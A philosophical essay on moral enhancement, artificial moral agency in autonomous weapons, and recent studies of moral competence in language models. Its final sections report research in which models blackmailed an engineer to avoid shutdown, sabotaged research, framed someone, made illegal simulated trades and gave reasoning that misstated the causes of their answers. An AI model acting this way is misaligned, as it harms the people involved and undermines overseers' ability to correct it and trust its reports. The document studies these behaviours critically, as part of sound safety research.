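Schaefer's second proposal is to reduce weakness of will, which he calls akrasia. One way is to strengthen people's general ability to act on their considered judgements. Another is to let them change particular desires that get in the way, as long as nobody pressures them to. In an example from Douglas, a woman has concluded after reflection that she ought to help the poor, but an unwanted hoarding instinct makes it hard for her to part with anything. If a drug weakened the instinct, she could act on her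 own conclusion.

Huck is also a problem for this proposal, because weakness of will stopped him from betraying Jim. Schaefer replies that the story is striking because such cases are unusual. He also argues that considered judgements usually take more into account than the inclinations that oppose them, so people have more reason to trust the judgements. His only evidence that cases like Huck's are unusual is that cases like the reluctant donor come to mind more often. Batson's experiment on assigning tasks gives him some further support, because participants who had favoured one worker agreed that this was less fair. A stronger will might have made them follow their own standard, and it would do the same for Frances if she still thought the queue was fair.

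However, a stronger will leads to better action only when the person's moral judgement is sound. Earp and colleagues point out that Himmler had firm but false moral beliefs, so the weaker his will, the better. Douglas gives a less extreme example of a woman who has concluded after reflection that she owes the poor nothing, but who feels unwanted sympathy for them because of social pressure. He uses it to show that increasing sympathy can reduce a person's freedom. Schaefer's policy would seem to let her take a drug to remove those feelings. Her conduct would then match her considered judgement, but the poor would get less.

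### Control over one's own feelings

Earp and colleagues agree with Schaefer that simply strengthening a moral feeling is unreliable. They compare it with making someone's hearing more sensitive, which would be miserable in a noisy place. It would be better to be able to hear faint sounds in a quiet room and tune out loud ones in a crowd. Similarly, grief counsellors may do their job better if they can distance themselves from their clients' pain.

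They therefore distinguish *first-order* moral capacities, such as empathy and a sense of fairness, from the *second-order* capacity to regulate them. To regulate empathy, a person must be able to recognise, consciously or not, when it is morally desirable to feel it or let it affect what she does, and to feel or suppress it accordingly. With this capacity, Frances would restrain her sympathy for the girl she has met and summon more for the three names on her list.

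Moral understanding is a more promising target for enhancement than sympathy alone because it includes how people weigh reasons, which a stronger feeling leaves unchanged. Earp and colleagues also think it helps with Agar's worry that raising people above the normal moral range would mean adjusting many dispositions at once. If a drug made ordinary moral education more effective, that education might improve several dispositions together. They add that someone already excellent in every respect but one might need only that one corrected.

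But the first part of the capacity already requires a good deal of moral understanding. To know when empathy is desirable, Frances must know that the unseen children have as strong a claim as the girl. A drug might help her calm down or concentrate, but it is hard to see how she could learn that from a drug. So Earp and colleagues are clearer about what a morally better person could do than about how a drug could help someone gain that ability.

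The second part could be dangerous without the first. Huck was ashamed of his reluctance to betray Jim. If he could have suppressed his sympathy whenever he thought it wrong, he would probably have turned Jim in. Frances could misuse the same control if she came to believe that the most frightened child should always go first. Whenever the three names began to trouble her, she could stop feeling anything for them.

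## Whether an artificial agent can act for reasons

A self-service till gives both the girl and the rude old man exact change, and it has no financial motive to shortchange them. Its conduct conforms to morality better than Beth's or Clara's, yet nobody thanks it for its honesty. It subtracts the price from the money in the tray, and it would keep back a penny from every customer just as smoothly if its owner set it to.

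Suppose a program could recognise that a man was in pain or trying to surrender, and this changed what it did. It might be acting for the right reasons, or it might, like a simple till, not be acting for reasons at all. Philosophers have argued about this mostly when discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further instructions from a human operator.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, offered two objections to autonomous weapons. They thought earlier critics had relied too much on faults that engineers might fix, such as poor targeting. They wanted objections that would hold however good the technology became, and that would not also rule out driverless cars.

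### Whether moral judgment fits into rules

John Danaher sets out the first objection in *Should we stop killer robots* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015). According to this objection, a machine can exercise moral judgment only if people can reduce moral judgment to a complete list of principles. Nobody can do this, so no machine can exercise moral judgment. Just war theory, the body of thought about when and how people may fight, expects those who fight to be capable of such judgment.

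Much of the support for the claim that nobody can codify moral judgment comes from the philosopher John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, would sometimes seem wrong. For example, people should return what they borrow, but not a knife to an owner who is drunk and furious. One could add an exception for furious owners, but a surgeon might be furious because she needs her scalpel back for an operation. Even philosophers who believe in general principles usually think that applying them takes judgment. A soldier following a rule against disproportionate force, for instance, still has to judge how much force is disproportionate.

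The claim that a machine would need such a code is weaker. Danaher points out that engineers can have a program infer patterns from many sample cases, without writing down any moral principles. They might also one day copy the workings of a human brain in a computer. Purves and colleagues cite Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher critical of artificial intelligence, who thought that no list of instructions could reproduce people's tacit knowledge. But a "list of instructions" could mean either a set of principles that a person can state or any series of calculations. A program that has learned from examples runs as a series of calculations, but these need not correspond to any such principle. McDowell's argument shows at most that people can't state all of morality in principles, while the objection needs the stronger claim that no calculation could match good moral judgment.

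Purves and colleagues accept that they may be wrong, but say that if they are right, the objection will apply to every future machine. Danaher is wary of such claims about what artificial intelligence can never do, because they tend to be disproved.

Even if the objection succeeded, people might still prefer the machine. Besides moral mistakes, a soldier can make empirical ones, such as taking a farmer for a gunman, and practical ones, such as firing too late. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgment that does so 5% of the time. Someone who insists on sending the soldier has to explain to the additional victims' families why his moral judgment justified those deaths.

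### Soldiers with bad reasons and soldiers with none

The second objection applies even if the machine always chooses correctly. Its first premise is that anyone who decides whether a person lives or dies must decide for the right reasons. Its second is that a machine can't act for reasons at all. It follows that there is a serious moral objection to letting a machine choose whom to kill. Purves and colleagues don't think this objection is absolute. A machine that made far fewer mistakes than soldiers might still be the better choice.

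Purves and colleagues support the first premise with two imaginary soldiers. Both fight on the just side and kill only people whom the laws of war allow them to kill. The Racist Soldier kills because he hates the enemy's race. Madock (2024) explains in *Robot warfare* that Purves and colleagues expect readers to find it wrong to send him, and think it is wrong because he acts for the wrong reasons.

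The other is the Sociopathic Soldier. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki 2021) quotes the original description of him. He doesn't enjoy hurting people, but he never treats the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason against it. Perhaps he joined the army because he loves following orders. Purves and colleagues argue that anyone who objects to sending him should object equally to sending a machine.

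Suppose that a racist, a conscientious soldier and a machine would each shoot the same men at a checkpoint. The racist would do it out of hatred. The soldier hates killing and would do it only because the men are about to attack a village. If the machine replaces the racist, the men die without anyone hating them, and nothing of value seems to be lost. Something does seem to be lost if it replaces the soldier. Acting for no reasons therefore seems worse than acting for good ones but better than acting for bad ones.

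Purves and Jenkins, two of the original authors, later accepted much of this. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, they and Skerker write that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about wrong reasons would favour replacing them with machines. The strength of the objection therefore depends partly on why soldiers kill.

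Some of the unease people feel about the Sociopathic Soldier doesn't apply to machines. We think something is wrong with a man who isn't moved by suffering, but we don't expect a landmine to be moved by it. We might also worry about what the soldier would do if his orders changed. That worry does apply to machines, since a machine that spares civilians only because it is instructed to will stop sparing them when its instructions change. But this is a worry about how the machine would behave in other circumstances, so it can't explain why a machine that never erred would be objectionable.

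Landmines raise another problem for Purves and colleagues. They accept that their objection would apply to a mine that can tell a soldier from a child and doesn't explode under the child, but not to an ordinary mine, because only the new one chooses whom to kill. They add that the new mine might still be an improvement overall. But it is strange that a mine should become open to a new objection by responding to something that matters morally.

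Dombrovszki questions whether soldiers need the right reasons at all. Just war theory traditionally requires right intention from those who take a state to war, and he thinks it may be enough for commanders to give their orders with the right intention. Armies want a machine that follows directions without any moral sense of its own, so he calls its resemblance to the sociopath "not a bug, but a feature". He also thinks the objection still applies to driverless cars, which may sometimes have to "choose" whom to hit. Purves and colleagues reply that cars exist for peaceful purposes and will rarely face such choices, but they would accept the consequence for cars if necessary.

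A commander's reasons plausibly matter, but they don't fully replace a soldier's. A commander may order an attack on everyone carrying a rifle across a certain bridge. A soldier there can notice that one of them is a boy carrying his dead father's rifle home. If a machine guards the bridge instead, perhaps nobody ever considers the boy in particular. Robert Sparrow raises a similar concern about autonomous weapons, saying that in some fundamental sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die.

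Madock's counterexample is less successful. He imagines a war in which machines fight only other machines in an empty zone, and both sides accept the result. Nobody dies, so he thinks the war must be permissible and any theory that forbids it because machines lack reasons must be false. But Purves and colleagues object to machines making decisions about life and death, and no machine makes one in this war. Other considerations can also outweigh their objection, so it wouldn't forbid the war even if it applied.

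### What acting for a reason requires

Madock also says that machines do, strictly speaking, have reasons for their decisions, though these may be hard for people to discover and won't be like human reasons. This is true if a "reason" is a fact that explains what happened. In that sense, the reason a lift stops at the third floor is that someone pressed the button. But this isn't a motivating reason, because the lift doesn't consider anything.

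A fact can be someone's motivating reason only if she represents it, which means that something in her stands for it. She must also treat the fact as favouring an act, and this must move her to act. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) gives the example of Aleks, who can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would injure nobody. He has to notice that the quick route would injure someone and count this against taking it. He also needs what Semler calls regulative control, so that his choice would change if the facts did. If the bystander moved out of the way, he could take the quick route.

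People can meet some of these conditions without the others. Someone who reads faces badly may treat pain as a strong reason to help but fail to notice when others are in pain. The Sociopathic Soldier notices the pain but doesn't count it as a reason. Clara, on the day her rent is due, sees that the coin is the girl's and counts this as a reason to give it to her, but keeps it anyway.

Meeting all three conditions isn't enough if they are connected in the wrong way. Suppose George sees that a child is falling off her bicycle and wants to help, and this thought agitates him so much that he stumbles and accidentally breaks her fall. The danger to the child moves him, and he treats it as a reason to help, but he doesn't stumble *for* that reason. To act for a reason, a person must do something because she takes the reason to favour doing it.

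Philosophers give different accounts of the mental states involved in acting for a reason. On one view, associated with Donald Davidson, an agent acts for a reason when a belief and a desire together cause her act in the right way. For example, a woman picks up the phone because she wants to talk to her friend and believes that he is calling. On another view, the agent must take something as a reason. Scanlon describes this attitude as something like a belief, while Mark Schroeder says that the consideration strikes the agent as salient when she thinks about the act. Purves and colleagues hold that machines lack the attitudes that either view requires. Skerker and colleagues think that acting for reasons requires beliefs and desires, and that these probably require consciousness.

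### Moral zombies and the functional reply

Consciousness here means *phenomenal* consciousness. A being has it if there is something it is like to be that being, for example if it feels pain. A system has *access* consciousness if information in one part of it is available to others, such as memory and reasoning. A philosophical zombie is an imaginary creature that works exactly like a human being but has no phenomenal consciousness, so it would pull its hand off a hot stove and scream without feeling anything.

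Semler reports that Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" because Véliz thinks they lack sentience and so lack both autonomy and responsiveness to reasons. Véliz says an agent must "feel the pull" of moral reasons to respond to them. Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves similarly argued in 2017 that robots can't make moral decisions or act for reasons because they lack consciousness. Raffaele Rodogno thinks nobody can fully grasp what "morally wrong" means without having felt moral emotions such as guilt. Rodogno compares this to a blind woman using a device that identifies colours. She could say correctly which things were red, but she would miss the connections between colours and moods that people know from seeing them.

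Semler defends the opposite view, that a being without phenomenal consciousness could meet every condition for acting for moral reasons. People usually detect pain through feeling, but they can also learn about it from a description or a medical chart. Treating pain as a reason means giving it weight when evaluating what to do, and regulative control requires only that this weighing guides the act. If a machine believed that helping a stranger was right, wanted to do what was right, and therefore helped him, it would, on Semler's account, have acted for a moral reason. It could even deserve praise, although praise meant to make it happy would be pointless.

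Semler replies to Véliz that people often feel the pull of a reason when they decide, but that they don't always need to. Sometimes they have to act against the strongest pull, and sometimes they feel equal pulls in both directions and follow their reasoning instead. Kant's grieving benefactor, who feels nothing for the people he helps, supports this. He lacks roughly what Véliz requires, though he isn't a zombie. Semler also thinks Rodogno asks too much, since the blind woman has the concept of red even if her grasp of it is incomplete, and nobody has a complete grasp of any concept.

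Semler's argument is weaker when it relies on examples of ordinary people. In one, a woman called Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country as she packs her passport, and there is nothing it is like for her to believe this. The example shows that a conscious person can have a belief without any particular feeling, but not that a being that had never felt anything could have beliefs. For that, Semler relies on leading theories of belief, which define it by its causes and effects, by the believer's patterns of behaviour or by internal representations. If one of those theories is correct, nothing obvious prevents an unconscious machine from having beliefs. Someone who thinks that only a conscious being can believe anything will reject all of them, and the example is no reason for that person to reconsider, because Kaitlyn is conscious.

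Desire is harder for the functional view, because on the features account of moral worth the agent has to care about what makes the act right for its own sake. A chess program "wants" to win in that it picks moves that make winning more likely, but few people think it cares about winning. Semler follows the common view that a desire is whatever combines with belief to produce action. On this view, a program that reliably chose to relieve pain, with no further goal, would want to relieve pain in the only sense that matters. Sceptics will reply that it doesn't care about the patients any more than the chess program cares about winning. More evidence about the program's behaviour wouldn't settle this, because both sides could accept all of it and still disagree about what caring is.

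In the doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that existing language models and systems that learn from rewards lack mental states, and so can't act intentionally. Semler also finds that they have only a minimal level of the competence that moral agency requires. So in 2025 a defender of the functional view and a sceptic like Véliz could agree about the machines then in use, while disagreeing about whether better machines could ever qualify without consciousness.

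### Sensitivity, worth and responsibility

Suppose the hospital where Frances works gives her waiting list to a program that ranks the children from their medical records. The engineers test the program much as one might test a person's disposition. They change a child's name, add an appealing photograph and invent a complaint from the parents, and the child's place on the list stays the same. Then they make her illness worse in the records, and she moves up. The program is sensitive to need, which is a right-making feature of putting one child before another, and irrelevant details affect its rankings less than they affected Frances's.

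The tests don't show whether the program deserves moral credit for its rankings. On either account of moral worth, that depends on what the program cares about. Véliz would say it can't deserve any credit because it feels nothing, while Semler thinks some future machine might. But the hospital can learn that the program puts the sickest children first without settling this question.

Before trusting a program in a situation that nobody has tested, one needs to know what it responds to, as well as whether its past answers were right. A rival program might have learned that very ill children usually have many doctors' letters in their files, and rank children by the number of letters. Its list could match the first program's for years. But if one busy practice then stopped writing letters, its patients would fall to the bottom of the list however ill they were.

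A machine can also respond to one thing that matters and miss another. The first program might fail to account for one child having already lost her place twice because of cancelled operations. Moral worth wouldn't make up for this, just as it doesn't make Markovits's dog-lover reliable when his dog is in danger. People can still trust a machine within limits, even if it never earns moral credit.

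Moral responsibility is different from moral worth. An agent is morally responsible for an act if people can fairly hold her to account for it, whether they praise her, blame her or do neither. Arthur is responsible for giving the right change, although his act has no moral worth. A three-year-old boy who gives his crying sister his biscuit may deserve some credit, although nobody would hold him responsible for his conduct as they would an adult.

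According to Skerker and colleagues, an agent capable of moral responsibility must be able to act intentionally and be physically free to act or not. She must also have a basic understanding of how her acts affect people and things, and be able to form intentions in response to reasons she recognises and carry them out. The ranking program responds to need, but it shows no sign of understanding how a delay affects a child, and it can't refuse to produce a list. Semler's thesis distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who can be responsible for those acts, so an artificial agent might one day act wrongly without being responsible for it.

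Sparrow's best-known objection to autonomous weapons is based on responsibility. He argues that nobody may wage war unless someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. If an autonomous weapon killed the wrong people, it would be unfair to blame its programmers, who might have warned the army of its limits, or the commander, who didn't control its choice. Blaming the machine would be pointless, because Sparrow thinks punishment requires suffering and the machine can't suffer. He concludes that nobody could justly be held responsible, so using the weapon would be wrong.

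Purves and Jenkins have replied that it is hard to see why it would matter that nobody could be blamed for the machine's mistakes if it never made any. But real machines do make mistakes. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that robots that must tell combatants from civilians will certainly err at times, and should therefore be able to interpret and respond to people's expressions of blame. This would be useful, just as it would be useful for the ranking program to correct itself whenever a nurse complained about a child's place. But adjusting in response to blame doesn't make a machine deserve it. A mother whose daughter waited too long would still want someone at the hospital to explain and apologize, even if the program's rankings improved.

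Madock sees a paradox in building machines that can be responsible for their acts. Responsibility requires moral reasoning at a human level, and he thinks any agent capable of that deserves full moral consideration. Armies want machines because they can send them into danger without such consideration, so a responsible machine would be no more useful to them than another soldier. The paradox depends on moral reasoning being enough for full moral consideration. If Semler is right, a machine might reason morally and be responsible without feeling anything, and it is at least debatable whether sending such a machine to its destruction would wrong it.

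Purves and colleagues also mention a "merit gap", the reverse of Sparrow's problem. If a machine did something admirable, there might be nobody to praise for it. They think this seems much less serious, and they are probably right. If the ranking program found a dangerously ill child whom everyone else had overlooked, her parents would lose little by having nobody to thank.

Semler nevertheless argues in the thesis that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to existing AI systems, even when their results are reliable and accurate, because this replaces moral actions with mere behaviour. This seems too strong for the waiting list. The doctors decided for good reasons that need should determine the order. If the program applies their decision more fairly than Frances did, the children gain a good deal and the hospital still acts on those reasons. Semler's argument is more convincing when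 the decision is about how much different considerations should count. If the hospital also let the program decide whether a child who had already waited through two cancellations should go before one who was slightly more ill, nobody might have considered what either child was owed.

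## Good behaviour and its reasons in language models

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of existing writing. They then train it further on sample conversations in which an assistant behaves as they want, or they let it produce answers and reward the ones they approve of. Both methods adjust the numbers inside the program until its answers are mostly the approved ones, but neither directly determines which features of a conversation those answers depend on. A model relies on a consideration, in a thin sense that leaves open whether machines can have reasons, if its answers change when that consideration does.

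### The same score from two different models

Suppose a chain of shops trains a model to answer complaints. A reviewer gives it a point whenever it offers a refund to someone the shop overcharged or refuses one to someone who paid the right price. In the 1,000 training messages, all 400 overcharged customers happened to write angrily, and the other 600 wrote calmly.

This training could produce Model A, whose offers depend on what the receipt shows, or Model B, whose offers depend on the customer's tone.

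| Customer | Messages in training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcharged and angry | 400 | Refund | Refund |
| Charged correctly and calm | 600 | No refund | No refund |
| Overcharged and calm | 0 | Refund | No refund |
| Charged correctly and angry | 0 | No refund | Refund |

Models A and B each earn all 1,000 points, so the points don't determine which one the shops end up with. That depends on other things, such as what the model learned from earlier text and which pattern is easier to compute. When an old woman writes to apologise for troubling anyone and mentions that she seems to have paid twice, A refunds her and B doesn't.

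The shops could add 50 calm messages from overcharged customers. B would then earn only 1,000 points out of 1,050, so further training would push it towards A. But if all 50 messages happened to include the word "twice", a model that refunded anyone who was angry or wrote "twice" would still earn all 1,050 points. More varied examples rule out more alternatives, but only those that get at least one training example wrong.

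In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) taught two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie, but with different explanations for them. They first trained each copy on texts discussing a document that explained the preferences. One document attributed them to a liking for affordable things and the other to pro-American values. They then trained both copies on exactly the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first model's answers favoured cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second model's answers were more pro-American on economic and cultural questions.

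The two models were trained differently before the cheese conversations, so the experiment doesn't show how often models drift apart by chance. But someone who read only those conversations could not have predicted which values each model would later express.

### Moral performance and moral competence

Julia Haas and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, published a paper in *Nature* in February 2026 on testing for this difference in moral matters. Its main distinction, according to UAB Reporter (2026), is between moral performance and moral competence. UAB Reporter is published by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. In these terms, Model B performs perfectly in training but has no competence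 in refunds.

Competence in this sense resembles what the features account of moral worth requires of a single act, but it is an ability rather than a form of moral credit.

Language models raise a special difficulty because they have trained on so much of what people have written about ethics. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) describes Haas and colleagues' worry about a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. A model that answers a famous dilemma well may be reproducing one of the thousands of published discussions of it.

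Haas and colleagues therefore want adversarial questions that are new to the models and hard to answer well by guessing what the questioner would like to hear. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who turns out to be a half-brother, a situation that few newspaper columns are likely to have discussed. They also want researchers to vary the wording and format of each scenario, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

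Other tests would check that the answer changes when it should. UAB Reporter gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party. A competent model's answer would depend on whether there is a party, but not on morally irrelevant details such as the day of the week. One could test Beth's fondness for children in much the same way.

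Someone has to decide beforehand which facts matter. That is easy for days of the week but harder where people disagree, such as over how much a grown son owes his parents. Haas and colleagues call this the problem of pluralism and suggest that it may take a worldwide effort to develop tests for particular cultures. May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though he allows that future ones might.

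### Finding what matters in a case

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues at the Australian National University had already tried to measure part of this ability in *Discerning What Matters* (2025). They gave 12 published moral scenarios to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to members of the public. Each had to pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them, say why they mattered, reach a judgement and list any missing information. Another 590 people, who did not know much about ethics, then compared pairs of answers. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and four did better at picking out the relevant features.

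Published scenarios usually leave out details that don't matter, which makes the relevant features easier to find. So Kilov and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 new stories that buried the relevant features among irrelevant ones and avoided loaded words like "steal". This time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model did significantly worse than the public at finding the relevant features, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing them. The estimates imply that people would have preferred Claude's list of features to the public's about 53% of the time in the first experiment and about 41% in the second. The models were no worse at giving reasons for the features they had found or at drawing a conclusion.

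This is decent evidence that tidy scenarios make models look better than they are, though the gaps are modest and the models are now old. GPT-4o helped rewrite the new stories, which may help explain why neither of the two OpenAI models did worse than the public, though Llama 3.3 didn't either. The professional philosophers whom Kilov and colleagues recruited for the second experiment did no better than the public. Either philosophers are no better at this than other people, or lay judges don't always recognise a better answer.

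Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reach a much more favourable conclusion, although Lazar is also one of Kilov's co-authors. They reanalyse MoReBench, a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote rubrics listing what a good analysis should mention. Strong models' free-form analyses usually satisfy only about 60–75% of a rubric, which had looked disappointing.

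Zhu and Lazar object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. A philosopher writing a rubric tries to list everything relevant, whereas someone giving an opinion on a dilemma develops a few points and leaves out others. Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write rubrics too. On 100 dilemmas, the rubrics from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 83.6%, 88.0% and 89.0% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics. In a separate comparison of 11 models, considerations found only in the models' rubrics outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' rubrics by more than two to one.

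They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule against tying a criterion to one line of argument. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite those criteria in more general terms and another model check the changes. The average score for the original analyses then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The complaint about mismatched tasks is convincing, so the low scores are weak evidence of incompetence. The high scores are also hard to interpret. Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model by current standards, captured 81.2% of the philosophers' content, although its own analyses scored only 54.4%. If a model that small does nearly as well as the best ones, listing considerations may just be easy for any model trained on a lot of writing about ethics. More general criteria are also easier to satisfy, whether or not the analysis is good.

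These results conflict less with Kilov's than the titles suggest. The dilemmas in MoReBench make the stakes explicit, and models had the most trouble with stories that did not. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could write good rubrics and still fail when it has to work out for itself what matters. They also say their results don't settle whether a model produces its judgements for the right sort of reasons.

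### Why a good justification is not enough

People often rate models' moral explanations highly. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes current systems as probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human. But a reader can't tell from an explanation alone why the model acted. Suppose Model B writes to an angry customer, "You paid £4 for a loaf that costs £2, so we owe you £2." The explanation is true and gives the fact that makes a refund right, but B offered the money because of her angry tone and would have refused a polite request.

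B can do this because learning to produce good explanations is different from learning to make good decisions, and training may reward each separately. If approved replies always include a sentence about the receipt, B can learn to add that sentence to every refund without anyone intending deceit. The explanation would then cite the receipt even though the decision did not depend on it.

Experiments have found this separation in real models, and *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites two of them. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's step-by-step explanation can systematically misrepresent what caused its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning text of newer models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, often fails to reflect how they reached an answer. The problem is not limited to machines, since Huck Finn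 also misdescribes his own best act.

Kasat and colleagues gathered over 600 responses from 13 models to six well-known dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. Other models classified each response by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Stage 4 appeals to law and social order, while stages 5 and 6 appeal to social contracts and universal principles. About half of human adults reason mainly at stage 4 and about a fifth at stages 5 and 6. Only 10% of the models' responses were at stage 4, and 86% were at stages 5 and 6. The results did not differ significantly whether the researchers asked directly, asked for step-by-step reasoning or told the model to answer as a moral philosopher.

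Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have acquired the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to it. The missing development is weak evidence by itself, because a motive with an odd origin can still respond to the right facts, and presumably a model's answer can too. They also find it suspicious that each model stays at nearly the same stage of moral reasoning whatever the dilemma. But a judge who appealed to people's rights in every case would also stay at one stage, and might still decide each case on its facts.

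Kasat and colleagues' most relevant finding is that some models, particularly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, regularly gave high-stage justifications for choices that fitted a lower stage better, which they call moral decoupling. In most of the models, justification and choice were broadly aligned. This comparison is also difficult to interpret, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasoning, not choices, and a person can argue for or against stealing the drug at any stage. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what developers train models to say, and that only evidence about a model's internal workings could confirm their interpretation.

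An explanation still has some value as evidence. A model produces each word partly on the basis of the words before it, so a stated reason can influence a decision only if it appears first. To find out whether an earlier reason did influence the decision, someone has to change the reason, or the fact it mentions, and see whether the decision changes too.

### The same case in different words

Libert and colleagues tested the decisions of nine models, rather than their explanations, in three simulated jobs. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6. In the first job, the model monitored a chemical plant with a growing leak and had instructions to wait for legal review. In the second, it advised a confused elderly customer who might or might not need a more expensive plan. In the third, a new user of a financial service asked how the service would use his data, and the model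 had instructions to prefer sending a link over answering directly. Each scenario ended with a single action that the model either took or didn't.

Libert and colleagues did not say which choice was right. They asked instead whether a model's choices followed any coherent policy, which they broke down into four conditions:

- *Stability.* Rewording the case without changing anything morally relevant should not change the choice.
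- *Monotonicity.* As one relevant quantity increases, such as the harm from the leak, the choice may switch but should not swing back and forth.
- *Decisiveness.* The same case should not produce opposite choices about half the time.
- *Pareto viability.* If everyone affected prefers one option and the relevant authority permits it, the model should choose that option.

Each scenario had five versions at each of five levels of stakes, and each version was run 100 times. At a single level of stakes, the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action differed by as much as 99 percentage points between versions. For eight of the nine models, the largest such gap was more than 50 points. No model met all four conditions in all three scenarios.

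If a model takes the action in a share *p* of runs at a given level of stakes, its decisiveness at that level is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when *p* is one half and 1 when the model always or never acts. If it chooses the option that everyone prefers in a share *c* of the clear cases, its Pareto viability is 2*c* − 1. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four scores.

A model can have a high overall score and still have a serious fault. In the financial scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall score, 0.81, with a decisiveness of 1.0 but a Pareto viability of only 0.43. These figures imply that *c* is about 0.72, so the model went against everyone's wishes in more than a quarter of the clear cases. In some of these, it gave the user specific information even after the legal team had said that the documents contained errors and the user had asked to read the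 policy online. The model acted rather like Anna, who tells her friend the truth without considering whether something else might matter more.

Libert and colleagues conclude that such systems cannot currently be aligned with any set of values. Three scenarios are too few to support that conclusion. The scenarios were designed so that either choice was defensible, and when considerations are finely balanced, a small change in wording may sway people too. Nobody tested people on the same versions. The results also showed clear signs of sensitivity to a relevant consideration. As the extra cost to the elderly customer rose from a trivial fee to half her monthly pension, the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet recommended the upgrade fell from 96% to 2%.

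But the gaps between versions are too large to ignore, and other work supports the same conclusion. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that very subtle changes to the labels in a prompt can alter a model's apparent moral preferences. Results were more mixed when Libert and colleagues reran an earlier scenario about illegal insider trading, varying the setting that controls how random a model's output is. DeepSeek V3.1 made the illegal trade in 5.3% of runs at one setting and 53.3% at another, while Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 essentially never made it at any setting.

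MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* observes that each new test uses a different definition of moral competence and so leads to a different conclusion. The four main experiments differ in what the models had to do and in what counted as success.

| Work | Models | Task | What the researchers assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilov and colleagues | 6 | Find and weigh what matters in a story | Lay people's preferences between written answers |
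| Kasat and colleagues | 13 | Answer six famous dilemmas | Kohlberg stage of the justification, and its fit with the choice |
| Zhu and Lazar | 7 in the main comparison | List criteria for analysing a dilemma | Overlap with philosophers' lists |
| Libert and colleagues | 9 | Take or withhold one action in a simulated job | Changes in the action when wording or stakes changed |

A model could therefore list nearly every consideration that a philosopher would and still act differently when someone rewords the case. Most of these experiments tested models' statements about morality, and only Libert's directly tested what the models' actions depend on, which is closer to what Haas and colleagues mean by competence.

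### Training on explained reasons

If different dispositions can produce the same approved behaviour, developers might do better to include the reasons for that behaviour in the training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a constitution that describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. According to Li and colleagues, the idea is that a model that has learned why a rule exists can work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't cover. They contrast this approach with teaching a model to follow clear rules, which they see as emphasised more in OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, than in Claude's constitution.

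*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the reasons add. In 2025 Anthropic had reported that models from several companies sometimes seriously misbehaved in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

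Researchers first trained a language model on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant in a very similar situation behaved properly. The rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then produced new conversations using extra instructions that led the assistant to discuss its values and the ethics of the situation, and deleted those instructions before training. The assistant behaved properly in both sets, but in the new set it usually explained why. Training on the new set lowered the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when every set was limited to the same number of conversations.

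A set of conversations in which the assistant faced no temptation worked even more efficiently. In these, a user described their own ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice based on the constitution. This set achieved as much as one 28 times its size that closely resembled the test. But when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude revised the advice to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%. So discussing ethics was not enough, and the quality of the advice mattered a great deal.

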